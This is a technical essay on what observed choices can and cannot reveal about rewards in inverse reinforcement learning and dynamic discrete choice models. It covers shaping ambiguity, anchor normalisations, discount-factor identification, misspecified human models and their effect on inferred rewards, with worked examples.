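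More flexible rewards make the problem worse. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, then for any scales μ(s), some reward function reproduces the observed policy exactly. One such reward, for any values V(s), is r(s, a) = μ(s) ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′). The choices then contain no information about the scales, so any estimate of them comes from the restrictions the analyst puts on the reward.

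## What choices leave undetermined, and how to settle it

Even if people choose exactly as the model assumes, and the analyst has unlimited data and so knows the policy π and the transition probabilities p without error, the analyst can't work out the reward, because many rewards lead to the same choices. To narrow them down, the analyst has to add an assumption or find a different kind of data. Except where stated, the shocks here are independent Gumbel draws with μ = 1.

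### More unknowns than observations

With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this leaves |S| unknowns, one per state. For Zurcher's bus engines, with 90 mileage bins and two actions, an analyst would have 90 independent probabilities from which to find 180 rewards.

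The missing numbers are the values of the states. Since ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the definition of Q gives

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′).

Cao and colleagues prove that, whatever numbers the analyst inserts for V, the resulting reward reproduces the policy exactly and has those numbers as its true values.

The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward equal to ln π(a|s). This reward fits the observed choices perfectly but doesn't explain them, because it is the policy that imitation learning would copy, written as a reward. If Zurcher replaces 1 per cent of engines at some mileage, the reward there is ln 0.01 = −4.6 for replacing an engine and −0.01 for keeping it. Every state is worth zero, so future states don't affect the predicted choices. If new engines wore out half as fast, this reward would still predict the old replacement probability at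 each mileage.

Now take two rewards with the same policy and subtract one formula from the other. The ln π terms cancel, so the rewards can differ only through their values. Writing h for the difference in values, every reward that fits as well as r has the form

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

The extra terms cancel from one step to the next. A person gains γh(s′) on entering the next state and loses h(s′) on leaving it, a loss equal to γh(s′) when discounted back one step. Only −h(s) remains, and it can't affect the choice because it is the same for every action in state s. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied terms of this kind in 1999 under the name *potential-based shaping*.

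### A redirected road

A driver at a junction can take road a to a car park (state 1) or road b to a riverside (state 2), where the trip ends. She takes road b 73 per cent of the time. She may like the riverside, which would give a reward of 1 for being in state 2, or she may like the drive, which would give a reward of 1 for taking road b. With γ = 1, either reward makes b worth 1 more than a, so the logit model predicts that she takes b with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73 per cent. Setting h = 1 at the riverside and 0 elsewhere turns the riverside reward into the road reward.

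The city then redirects road a to end at the riverside too. Under the riverside reward, the two roads are now equally good and she takes b 50 per cent of the time, but under the road reward she still takes b 73 per cent of the time. No amount of data from before the change could show which prediction is right.

The same thing happens whenever the transition probabilities change from p to some new p′. Using r_h in place of r then has the same effect as adding a false bonus of

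γ [ Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − Σ p′(s′|s, a) h(s′) ]

to each action. For road a, the bonus is 0 − 1 = −1, which is why the road reward wrongly holds drivers back from a if what they like is the riverside.

This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, because their rewards may depend on the state a person reaches as well as on the starting state and action. A bonus for arriving at the riverside would apply to road a as soon as the city redirected it there, and the prediction would be the correct 50 per cent. The prediction goes wrong when the analyst averages over next states and records the bonus as a property of road b.

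### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually settle the question with an anchor action, whose reward they assume they know in every state. This supplies the |S| missing numbers. The method combines Hotz and Miller's use of choice probabilities with a result that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published in 2002. Kang sets it out in steps. If the anchor's reward is 0, its action value is only the discounted value of the next state, so

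V(s) = γ Σ p(s′|s, anchor) V(s′) − ln π(anchor|s).

This gives one linear equation per state, with no unknown rewards. The analyst solves these equations for V and then computes every other reward from the formula for r above.

For example, market traders decide each month whether to run a stall, with a monthly discount factor of γ = 0.9. Traders who have a stall keep it going in 69.4 per cent of months, and those without one open a stall in 45.5 per cent. The analyst assumes that the reward for a month without trading is 0. Then V(no stall) = −ln 0.545 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.07 and V(stall) = 0.9 × 6.07 − ln 0.306 = 6.65. The inferred reward for a month of trading is 0.3 with an existing stall and −0.7 with a new one, so opening a stall seems to lower that month's reward by 1.

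But suppose a trader who gives up can sell the stall for 2, and the true rewards are 0.5 for a month of trading, −3 for opening a stall and 2 for selling it. These rewards produce exactly the same choice probabilities as the analyst's estimates. The analyst's opening cost of 1 is really the loss from buying a stall for 3 and reselling it for 2. The estimated monthly profit is too low by 0.2, the cost of leaving 2 units tied up for another month at γ = 0.9.

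Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, because for any policy there is a reward with the anchor at zero that fits it, so choices cannot refute the assumption, but a wrong anchor can still lead to wrong predictions.

The anchor can be nonzero, or even partly unknown. Rust estimated the cost of replacing an engine, but he assumed that it was the same at every mileage and that running costs at zero miles were zero. These assumptions also fix 90 numbers. They would fail if, for example, worn engines had a lower trade-in value, just as the trader's anchor fails because of the resale price.

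van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If the reference policy always takes one action, this is an ordinary anchor. If it takes all actions equally often, the rewards in each state must add up to a known number, often zero. A total of zero may look neutral, but it implies that a driver's options in a traffic jam are on average as pleasant as those on an empty road. A more credible source for the average is a separate data set that records actual rewards, such as profits.

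### Restricting the form of the reward

A parametric reward such as θ·x, which has only a few weights, avoids the problem only if no combination of its features is equivalent to a shaping term. Suppose an analyst of cycling routes includes the net climb of each road (its end height minus its start height). Every route between the same two points has the same total net climb, so the choices can't determine its weight. The net climb is a shaping term in which h is the height. Metres ridden uphill don't have this problem, because a hilly route has more of them than a flat one. When the data can't determine a weight, the curvature matrix in the software output has no inverse.

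Leaving out a feature can also settle the question wrongly. If the model of the redirected road has a feature for the riverside but none for road b, it will attribute all of b's popularity to the riverside.

Some IRL methods assume that the reward depends on the state alone, r(s). This assumption selects the riverside reward, because a bonus for taking road b isn't allowed. It also has consequences that data can refute. With a state-only reward, the log odds between two actions can come only from where they lead:

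ln π(a|s) − ln π(b|s) = γ [ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) − Σ p(s′|s, b) V(s′) ].

This gives |S|(|A| − 1) equations in |S| unknown values. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists only if some set of values satisfies every equation.

Even then, the reward may not be unique. Suppose a worker alternates between home and one of several offices. Adding 1 to the reward for being at home and subtracting 1/γ from the reward for every office doesn't change her choices, because a day at some office follows each stay at home and the two changes cancel after discounting. We can therefore infer which office she prefers, but not whether she prefers home to the offices. If she can also stay at home for the day, this ambiguity goes away.

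Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, has different actions that can lead to them. When each action has only one possible outcome, choices determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. When outcomes are uncertain, the same condition works if each state has enough actions with sufficiently different effects.

Adversarial IRL depends on this assumption to separate the reward from the value of future states. Kang shows that the separation also requires deterministic transitions, suitably connected states and adversarial training that reaches its exact solution.

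### Watching behaviour in more than one setting

An analyst can observe the same people after their environment changes, instead of assuming more about the reward. If drivers take road b half the time after the city redirects road a, they like the riverside. If they still take road b 73 per cent of the time, they like road b itself.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough. The reward is the same in both, so setting the two versions of its formula equal gives |S||A| equations for the 2|S| unknown values. Some changes don't settle the reward. For example, if the city reroutes road a from the car park to a shopping centre, the new data show how much drivers like one destination compared with the other, but not whether they like road b itself or the riverside.

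Small changes to where a road leads can distinguish the two rewards in theory, but require too many trips in practice. If road a leads to the riverside on 5 per cent of trips, drivers should choose road b 72.1 per cent of the time under the riverside reward and 73.1 per cent under the road reward. Separating these predictions by two standard errors takes about 8,000 trips, compared with about 20 when the city redirects the road completely. The main assumption is that the reward stays the same, which is more plausible for one driver before and after roadworks than for drivers in two different cities.

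People with different horizons can supply the same kind of evidence. For example, the market trader may be in her last month before retiring, after which the stall will be worth nothing to her if she keeps it. Trading then brings 0.5 and selling the stall brings 2, so she trades with probability 18 per cent. The analyst who assumed that not trading is worth 0 would predict 57 per cent and so discover the mistake.

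The theorem for two environments also covers two people with the same reward but different discount factors. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result that observing experts with different planning horizons can determine both the rewards and the discount factors. The analyst has to assume that the horizon is the only relevant difference between the experts. This may not hold for older and younger workers, for example, because older workers have shorter careers ahead of them but may also want different things from a job.

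### The discount factor

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows γ. If γ is unknown, the ambiguity is worse, because the formula for r gives a reward that fits the choices perfectly for every 0 ≤ γ < 1, even with an anchor action. For example, an analyst who anchors not trading at zero estimates a monthly profit of 0.3 from an existing stall if γ = 0.9. If γ = 0, the same choices imply a profit of 0.82, the log odds of keeping the stall. Researchers therefore usually fix γ at a plausible value such as 0.95.

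Rust could test γ = 0 against γ = 0.9999 only because he restricted the shape of the cost function. If running costs could take any value in each mileage bin, both values of γ would fit the replacement records equally well.

A better source of information is a difference that affects the future but not the present. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the term *exclusion restriction* for the assumption that some action has the same immediate reward in two states that lead to different futures. They give the example of American drug insurance in which patients paid 25 per cent of costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510 and then the full price until it reached $5,726. A patient who looks ahead cuts back as spending approaches $2,510, whereas one who ignores the future cuts back only after reaching it. Another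 example is a petrol loyalty scheme whose members buy more often as they get closer to a reward.

The calculation is simple when one action ends the process. Suppose readers of serialised fiction can quit at any time for a reward of 0. The value of reaching the next chapter is then −ln π(quit) at that chapter, so

log odds of reading on = r + γ E[ −ln π(quit at the next chapter) ].

For example, two serials might have equally enjoyable current chapters, but at the next chapter 40 per cent of readers quit the first and 10 per cent quit the second. The values of reaching that chapter are then 0.92 and 2.30. If 70 per cent of readers continue with the first serial now and 89 per cent continue with the second, the log odds of continuing differ by 1.24. Dividing this by the difference in value, 1.39, gives a discount factor of γ = 0.90.

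One exclusion restriction doesn't generally determine the discount factor γ. Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states and two actions in which γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 both fit the data exactly. This can happen because future value itself depends on γ, so a person who puts little weight on a large difference in future value can behave like one who puts a lot of weight on a small difference. Abbring and Daljord also prove that the values of γ consistent with the data are isolated points, with only finitely many outside any neighbourhood of 1. In problems where an action ends the process or resets it, such as replacing an engine, a suitable exclusion restriction determines γ uniquely.

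According to Abbring and Daljord, many applied studies misread Magnac and Thesmar when they cite them for the claim that one such restriction is always enough. Magnac and Thesmar's restriction concerned the difference between two whole sequences of choices, which depends on future rewards and is hard to justify in practice.

These results depend on knowing the distribution of the shocks. Abbring and Daljord report that Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showed earlier that every γ between 0 and 1 is possible if the analyst assumes only that the shocks have a continuous distribution and satisfy conditional independence. A model of people who give extra weight to the present needs two discount parameters, one for the step from now to later and one for each step after that. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the analyst then needs at least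 two exclusion restrictions.

### Which predictions survive a wrong normalisation

An analyst doesn't always need the true reward, because data can determine some counterfactual predictions even when they don't determine the model. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows this and gives two examples, a firm's decisions to enter and leave a market and a model of how farmers use land. In both, the data determine some predictions but not others.

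For the market trader example, the table compares the true rewards with the rewards inferred by the analyst who ignored the resale price. In the current environment, both imply that 46 per cent of traders without a stall open one each month.

| Question | True rewards | Resale price ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Visible gain from always trading instead of never, starting without a stall | 2.0 | 2.0 |
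| Share opening a stall if the city charges a fee of 1.5 | 29% | 29% |
| Share opening a stall if the city taxes the opening cost at 50 per cent | 29% | 40% |
| Share opening a stall if thieves take a fifth of running stalls each month | 32% | 42% |
| Value of already having a stall | 2.58 | 0.58 |

A fee of known size is safe because it changes both sets of rewards by the same amount, so they still differ only by a shaping term. Removing an option is safe for the same reason. The tax isn't safe, because its size depends on the opening cost, which is 3 in reality but 1 in the analyst's estimate. Theft isn't safe either, because it changes the transition probabilities, as the redirected road did. A change in γ would cause similar problems.

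We can safely compare two policies under the same starting point, transitions and γ, which are the conditions van der Laan and colleagues rely on for their estimator. But we can't safely compare people in different states, because each state has its own h. So although the records show exactly how often a trader opens a stall, they can't show how much better off she is with one than without one.

Partial knowledge may still be useful for a fragile prediction. If the resale price is between 0 and 2, the true opening cost is between 1 and 3, and a 50 per cent tax on it is between 0.5 and 1.5. The share of traders who open a stall under the tax is therefore between 29 and 40 per cent. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop this approach in general in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*. They show that when the target is a single number, such as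 an average change in welfare, the possible answers form an interval, and they provide methods for computing its ends and allowing for sampling error.

### What nesting changes

Sequential choices, like single choices, determine the weights only relative to the scale of the shocks. A nested model has several scales, and an analyst can estimate their ratios if the reward has a restricted form. In the bridge example, the analyst can estimate that the scale at the fork is half the scale at the first junction. But doubling both scales and all the rewards leaves every probability the same, so the analyst still has to fix one overall scale. The analyst can use a known price to set it, such as the $8,000 cost of an engine in Zurcher's case.

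An unrestricted reward leaves λ undetermined, just as it does the separate scales of nested recursive logit. With nested logit shocks, the formula for a perfectly fitting reward becomes

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + (1 − λ) ln π(nest of a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′).

Any λ between 0 and 1 can fit the observed choices. An anchor action determines V for each λ, but not λ itself. To determine λ, the analyst needs either a restriction on the reward, such as the same weight on time for every option, or data in which the choice set changes.

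This limits which predictions are safe. For a given λ, every normalisation of the reward gives the same forecast of car use after the red bus is withdrawn, but that forecast is either 59 or 50 per cent, depending on how the analyst grouped the options.

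## When the assumptions about how people choose are wrong

Fixing the reward of one action, or watching people in a second environment, gives the right answer only if people choose the way the model assumes. If they don't, more data makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate. However, each wrong assumption distorts the estimated reward differently, and many produce signs that an analyst can look for.

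### Options that people never considered

Suppose all the commuters in a town have weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.4 per dollar, so they value their time at $15 an hour. The highway takes 24 minutes and costs $3, and the back road takes 31 minutes and costs nothing. Commuters who know both routes take the highway 38 per cent of the time. But half the commuters have never heard of the back road, so the highway's overall share is 69 per cent. An analyst who knows the weight on cost but puts both routes in everyone's choice set will conclude that commuters value their time at $43 an hour.

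When a person doesn't notice an option, the model still treats it as one they rejected. It therefore overestimates how much they like the features that distinguish their choice from that option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she notices only their flashy packet. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, fuller packet infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

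A large price change can expose the error. If the toll rises to $20, almost everyone who knows the back road will use it, but half the town stays on the highway, where the softmax predicts hardly anyone. The analyst can then add a parameter q for the share of people who consider both routes:

P(highway) = (1 − q) + q e^(V_highway) / (e^(V_highway) + e^(V_back road)).

This repair works only if tolls vary enough to reveal the floor. Even then, commuters who would pay any toll to save seven minutes produce the same floor as commuters who don't know about the other route. Asking people which routes they know is probably the cheapest way to tell the two groups apart.

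Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that watches a person cross a grid containing lava and infers the person's reward from the path. They varied both the person's real choice set and the set the robot assumed, and ran 24 trials for each kind of mismatch. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that assumes the correct set, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| Person's best option | Assumed choice set | Mean regret |
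|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Too small | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Too large | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Overlaps with the real one | −0.001 |
| Only in the assumed set | Too large | 0.23 |
| Only in the assumed set | Overlaps with the real one | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. The average in the bottom row comes largely from a few disasters, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In such cases, the person picks the better of two bad paths, but the robot assumes the person chose from a set in which every other path was better than both. The robot concludes that the person is trying to spend as long as possible in the lava, when the person is trying to spend as little time there as possible.

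The values 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite because swapping the two sets turns one mistake into the other. These errors cancel only if the analyst is as likely to list too few options as too many. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a larger set, which makes the error in the worst row less likely. That advice is reasonable when people consider many options, including the best one. It would not have helped with the peanuts, where adding the unnoticed packet to the assumed set reverses the inference. Listing too few options is easier to detect, because a choice from outside the assumed set proves that the set is wrong.

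### Near-copies of the same movement

Robots that learn from demonstrations often use a softmax over complete trajectories. An arm can carry a mug across a table in endless slightly different ways, so the red-bus problem can arise with any number of near-identical options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people behave as the softmax predicts when options are this similar.

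Participants chose a path around an obstacle. One group of 40 saw a path on the left, an equally short one on the right and a bad path included as an attention check, and 47.5 per cent went left. A second group of 37 also saw two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The softmax predicts that the left share will fall to 23 per cent, but 41 per cent went left. A statistical test rejected the softmax prediction at the 5 per cent level.

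Bobu and colleagues propose dividing the weight of each trajectory ξ by the number of similar ones available:

P(ξ) ∝ e^(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′),

where R is the total reward and the sum runs over all the available trajectories, including ξ itself. The similarity s is highest for trajectories with identical features and shrinks towards 0 as their features diverge. If the three right-hand paths count as copies, the left share stays at 47.5 per cent, which is compatible with the data. Nested logit would match the observed 41 per cent with a λ of about 0.25. But with only 37 people, the sampling error allows any λ from 0 to about 0.9, so the experiment is better evidence against the plain softmax than for any particular replacement.

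Unlike nesting, the new rule needs no tree, which is an advantage when trajectories vary continuously. But it calculates similarity from the features alone, whereas λ is estimated from people's choices. The new rule therefore can't detect when people treat two similar-looking movements as quite different.

The correction can also predict behaviour that no population of utility maximisers would show, as nested logit can when λ is too high. Suppose options A and C are equally good, and the analyst adds a poor option B, with a reward 2 lower, that counts as a near-copy of A. The correction then halves A's weight, while B adds little weight of its own, so adding B raises C's share from 50 to 64 per cent.

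Near-copies distort the reward inferred with a plain softmax. A demonstration with many close neighbours gets a low probability under every candidate reward, so the model learns too little from it, while it learns too much from a demonstration with few. In simulations, each model recovered the reward better when the choices came from that same model, so whether the correction helps depends on how people actually choose.

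An estimate that changes when the analyst draws a new sample of alternative trajectories is a warning sign. Bobu and colleagues checked for this with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the correction made estimates from a single demonstration more consistent, but only with samples of 100 trajectories or fewer. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the plain softmax was more consistent than the correction at small sample sizes. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the test measured how stable the estimates were, not how accurate.

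The same assumption enters the training of AI systems on human feedback. People choose between two outputs, and a reward model scores each output and predicts the choice with a two-option softmax, which has the IIA property. Suppose two drafts of one answer share most of their unobserved merits, so λ = 0.5, and one is better by 0.5. People pick the better draft 73 per cent of the time, but with the same gap between two unrelated answers, they pick the better one 62 per cent of the time. A reward model with one noise scale fits a gap of 1 to the 73 per cent, so it overstates the value of small edits by a factor of two. If people instead pick the best of three equally good answers, and two are near-copies, the copies can divide the choices between them, which gives the third answer a higher score.

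### Different people who look like a nest

In nested logit, similar options compete because they share unseen factors, but differences in taste between people can have the same effect. Suppose half the commuters in a town value any bus at 1.8 more than the car, and the other half at 1.8 less. Every commuter follows conditional logit, with a separate random draw for each bus. When the company adds the red bus, the car's share is 7.6 per cent among those who prefer the bus and 75.2 per cent among those who prefer the car. Its overall share is 41.4 per cent, the same as a nest with λ = 0.5 gives.

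| | One population, buses in a nest | Two groups, no nest |
|---|---|---|
| Car share with one bus | 50% | 50% |
| Car share with two buses | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| Car share with three buses | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Chance that a commuter drives on both of two days (two buses) | 17% | 29% |
| Average gain in expected utility from the red bus | 0.19 | 0.38 |

An analyst who fits a nested logit to the two groups concludes that commuters are indifferent between bus and car, though none of them are, and underestimates the benefit of the red bus by half. The mistake is hard to see in total ridership but shows up in the fourth row, because people with stable tastes repeat their choices more often than they would if each day's choice were a fresh draw.

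A *latent class* model deals with this by estimating a few groups, each with its own weights θ_c and population share w_c. *Mixed logit* replaces the groups with a continuous distribution of weights. For one person's recorded choices, the latent class probability is

Σ_c w_c Π_t P(choice t | θ_c).

The product is inside the sum because each person belongs to the same group every day, which is how the model uses a person's repeated choices. With only one choice per person, the analyst can distinguish taste from nesting only by their substitution patterns, and the table shows how similar those can be.

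The drawback is that the analyst has to assume the number of groups or the shape of the distribution. The log-likelihood is also no longer concave, and a sequential model requires solving the soft Bellman equation separately for each group or simulated set of weights. Nests and groups can also coexist. Tran and colleagues list several sources of correlation that analysts confuse, including shared roads, nested shocks and lasting differences between travellers. They advise stating which source a model represents and which substitution test would distinguish it from a model with independent draws.

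### Habits and unseen factors that last

The analyst can also mistake the difference between the two groups of commuters for habit. With two buses in service, someone who drove yesterday has a 69 per cent chance of driving today, compared with 22 per cent for someone who took a bus. If the analyst adds yesterday's choice to the state and fits one θ for everybody, the estimates show a strong habit, although nobody in the town has one. The analyst might then recommend a month of free bus travel to get drivers into the habit of using the bus, but the drivers would go back to their cars when the month ended.

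Leaving out a real habit causes the reverse error. Suppose a commuter switched to the highway during roadworks on the back road and never switched back. If the model's state doesn't include her history, the model attributes her trips to a liking for highways or a high value of time. Tran and colleagues point out that the state in a recursive route model must include everything relevant to later decisions, and that memory and habitual plans are often missing.

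Researchers can separate the two explanations by using past events that no longer affect the options. If commuters who faced roadworks last year still choose different routes from otherwise similar commuters, lasting tastes can't be the reason. The reason could be habit, or something the commuters learned about the highway while the back road was closed. The test needs long records and a past disruption that affected only some people, more or less by chance.

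Persistent factors that the analyst doesn't observe can bias the estimated reward, even when the analyst isn't studying habit. Rust's model assumes there are no such factors. Suppose instead that half of a fleet's engines are bad and have a 3 per cent chance of replacement every month, while the rest have a 0.5 per cent chance. The overall replacement rate starts at 1.75 per cent. After two years, many of the bad engines have been replaced, and the rate among the remaining original engines is 1.4 per cent. This makes high-mileage engines seem less in need of replacement, so the analyst underestimates how fast running costs rise with mileage. One sign of this problem is that replacement rates differ persistently between buses with the same mileage.

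A model can correct for this by giving each engine a hidden type or letting its shocks persist over time. The likelihood must then average over all the hidden histories that could have led to the recorded choices. Rawat and Rust describe methods that do this recursively but call them burdensome. Bayesian methods from 2009 instead simulate the hidden shocks along with the weights, so they can relax the independence and Gumbel assumptions.

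### Mistaken beliefs

Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs about what follows each action match the real probabilities. The bridge from the first section leads to a queue 30 per cent of the time and takes 12.2 minutes on average, against 11 for the river road. A commuter with a weight of −0.1 per minute believes that the queue appears 60 per cent of the time. The bridge seems 5.4 minutes slower to her instead of 1.2, so she avoids it more often than she would if she knew the true probabilities. The analyst, who uses the true probabilities, estimates her weight at −0.45 per minute. If she instead believes that the queue appears only 10 per cent of the time, she slightly prefers the bridge, and the estimate is +0.13, which wrongly implies that she likes longer trips.

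One possible sign of such an error is that the weight on minutes changes from one junction to the next. Another is that someone new to the area changes her routes while the traffic stays the same. The methods that learn directly from observed transitions don't avoid the problem, because they use what actually happened next in place of what the person expected. Rawat and Rust stress that this substitution itself assumes rational expectations.

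If the reward is known, an analyst can instead infer people's beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Axel Anderson and colleagues of how professional tennis players choose where to aim each serve. The study assumes that a player gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, and estimates the player's beliefs about how each serve affects the chance of winning. It attributes the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. But few activities have such an obvious reward, and the study also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take. In most other settings, the analyst would have to ask people what they expect.

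*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) presents a way to separate people's goals from their beliefs when they compare short clips of behaviour. In the paper's example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. Clip A shows one step to the left edge of a grid, and clip B shows two steps. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end may prefer B, but someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that the robot will reappear on the right near the treasure, prefers A.

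A common model scores each clip by the rewards in it, which gives A −1 and B −2, so it can't explain a preference for B. Another model scores each step by its advantage, the gap between the best action value in the real environment and the value of the action taken, with its sign reversed. If the person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, this model explains a preference for A by inventing a large reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy use a score called the *bootstrapped return*,

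Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),

where s_T is the last state in the clip and V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, whether right or wrong. The mistaken hope about the left edge goes into V, and r remains the cost per step and the value of the treasure.

Their *Alignment Theorem* assumes that some reward function describes the person's preferences over complete futures, with almost no discounting. It also assumes that the person judges each clip by imagining one fixed way in which the future will unfold, whose long-run pattern doesn't depend on where the clip ends. Under these assumptions, if r and V together reproduce all the person's comparisons, then r ranks complete futures correctly. The method also works for people who ignore the future, because V can be zero.

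If both clips in every pair start in the same state, and the outcome of each move is certain, the analyst can add a shaping term h(s′) − h(s) to the reward and subtract h from V without changing any comparison. The false reward at the left edge could then return. To prevent this, the analyst has to show people pairs of clips that start in different states. Drivers' logs and other records of ordinary behaviour don't provide such pairs.

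### Can behaviour separate values from irrationality?

Mistaken beliefs are one of many reasons people fail to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an analyst cannot infer both a person's values and her irrationality from her behavior without further assumptions, even if the analyst knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

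They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The softmax with the soft Bellman equation is one planner, and a procrastinator has another. The analyst sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and for any reward, some planner produces that policy. Suppose the commuter always takes the shorter route. She may dislike travel time and plan well, or she may love travel time and plan so badly that she always gets the least of it. In general, if −p is the planner that applies p to the negative of any reward it is given, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Both accounts predict the same behavior in every environment, so observing her in more places can't distinguish them. An assistant that wrongly concluded she loves travel time would send her on the longest route it could find.

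Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out the second account, even though it seems contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate the policy, so together they need a program about as long as the policy's own, or longer.
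2. Some useless explanations are barely longer than the policy. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and always output the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere. Or she could be perfectly greedy, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
3. These explanations are therefore among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to a program, so simplicity can't tell a sensible reward from its opposite.
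4. A sensible explanation says where and by how much she errs, which takes information that the policy doesn't contain, so it is longer.

The first three steps are proved for any programming language in which operations such as "reverse the sign" are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of questions, so choosing between explanations requires something beyond the behaviour itself. The conclusion about reversed rewards is already damaging and doesn't depend on the fourth step.

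The argument matters less for forecasting. A commuter who loves travel time but plans backwards, choosing the options she likes least, will respond to a closed bridge just as an ordinary commuter does, if the analyst keeps the planner paired with the reward. Problems arise when someone uses the reward to judge whether she is better off or to act on her behalf.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add assumptions about the person's values or planning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review several attempts to model irrational people, some of which predate this argument. In 2016, Owain Evans and colleagues assumed a particular bias, a form of discounting that overweights the near future. Sumeet Singh and colleagues later allowed for different attitudes to risk. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried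 to learn the planner from data in a separate step from the reward, and reported serious practical difficulties. If the analyst learns the planner on tasks with known rewards, as in tennis, the problem becomes solvable in principle, but only by assuming that people plan the same way on other tasks.

Experiments suggest that a rough model of irrationality may be enough to infer rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biased people in random MDPs and in a driving task. Treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy led to very poor estimates of the reward. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was much better than assuming noise alone. The analyst still has to know the type of bias, which the experimenters knew because they had simulated it. Rawat and Rust (2026) found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly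 rational people.

### How much a small mistake matters

No model of people is exact, so an analyst would like a guarantee that a nearly correct model yields a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows first that no general guarantee exists. When actions are continuous, the paper constructs, for any set of recorded actions, a person whose choice probabilities almost match the model's but whose inferred weights are badly wrong. The construction changes the probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. This hardly changes overall behaviour, but the likelihood depends on exactly those actions.

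Real people are unlikely to deviate in such an inconvenient way, so Hong and colleagues also look for conditions that exclude it. If the true θ is unique, and the log-probability of every choice curves downwards in θ at a rate of at least c, then

average of |θ̂ − θ|² ≤ (2/c) D,

where θ̂ is the estimate and D measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the states people visit. A better model of people then guarantees a smaller bound on the error. D is in turn at most proportional to the error in a person's beliefs or discount factor. For beliefs the multiplier contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 but 100 million at Rust's γ of 0.9999, so the guarantee says nothing useful about bus engines.

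The curvature condition is also strict, because the theorem requires it to hold in every state separately. A single choice between two routes fixes only one combination of the weights on time and money, so the log-probability is flat in some direction and c is zero. Varying the prices solves this problem only for the log-likelihood as a whole.

Hong and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using experiments with a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad in a spacecraft-landing game. They trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position shrank steadily. This is encouraging, but errors are harder to detect when the reward has several weights.

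Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. They object to the uniqueness and curvature conditions and measure errors differently. Their distance between two rewards ignores shaping terms and rescales both rewards to the same size. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

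Much of the disagreement comes from this choice of measure. Suppose a commuter prefers the back road by 0.01, so she takes the highway 49.75 per cent of the time under the softmax. A small quirk that the model omits raises this to 50.25 per cent, so the analyst infers that she prefers the highway by 0.01. The squared error that Hong and colleagues use is a negligible 0.0004, but the distance that Skalse and Abate use is 1, the largest possible, because the ranking has reversed. Whether the mistake matters depends on what 0.01 is worth to her. If her weight on cost is −0.4 per dollar, it is worth 2.5 cents a trip. If her choices are so noisy that the weight is only −0.002 per dollar, it is worth $5 a trip.

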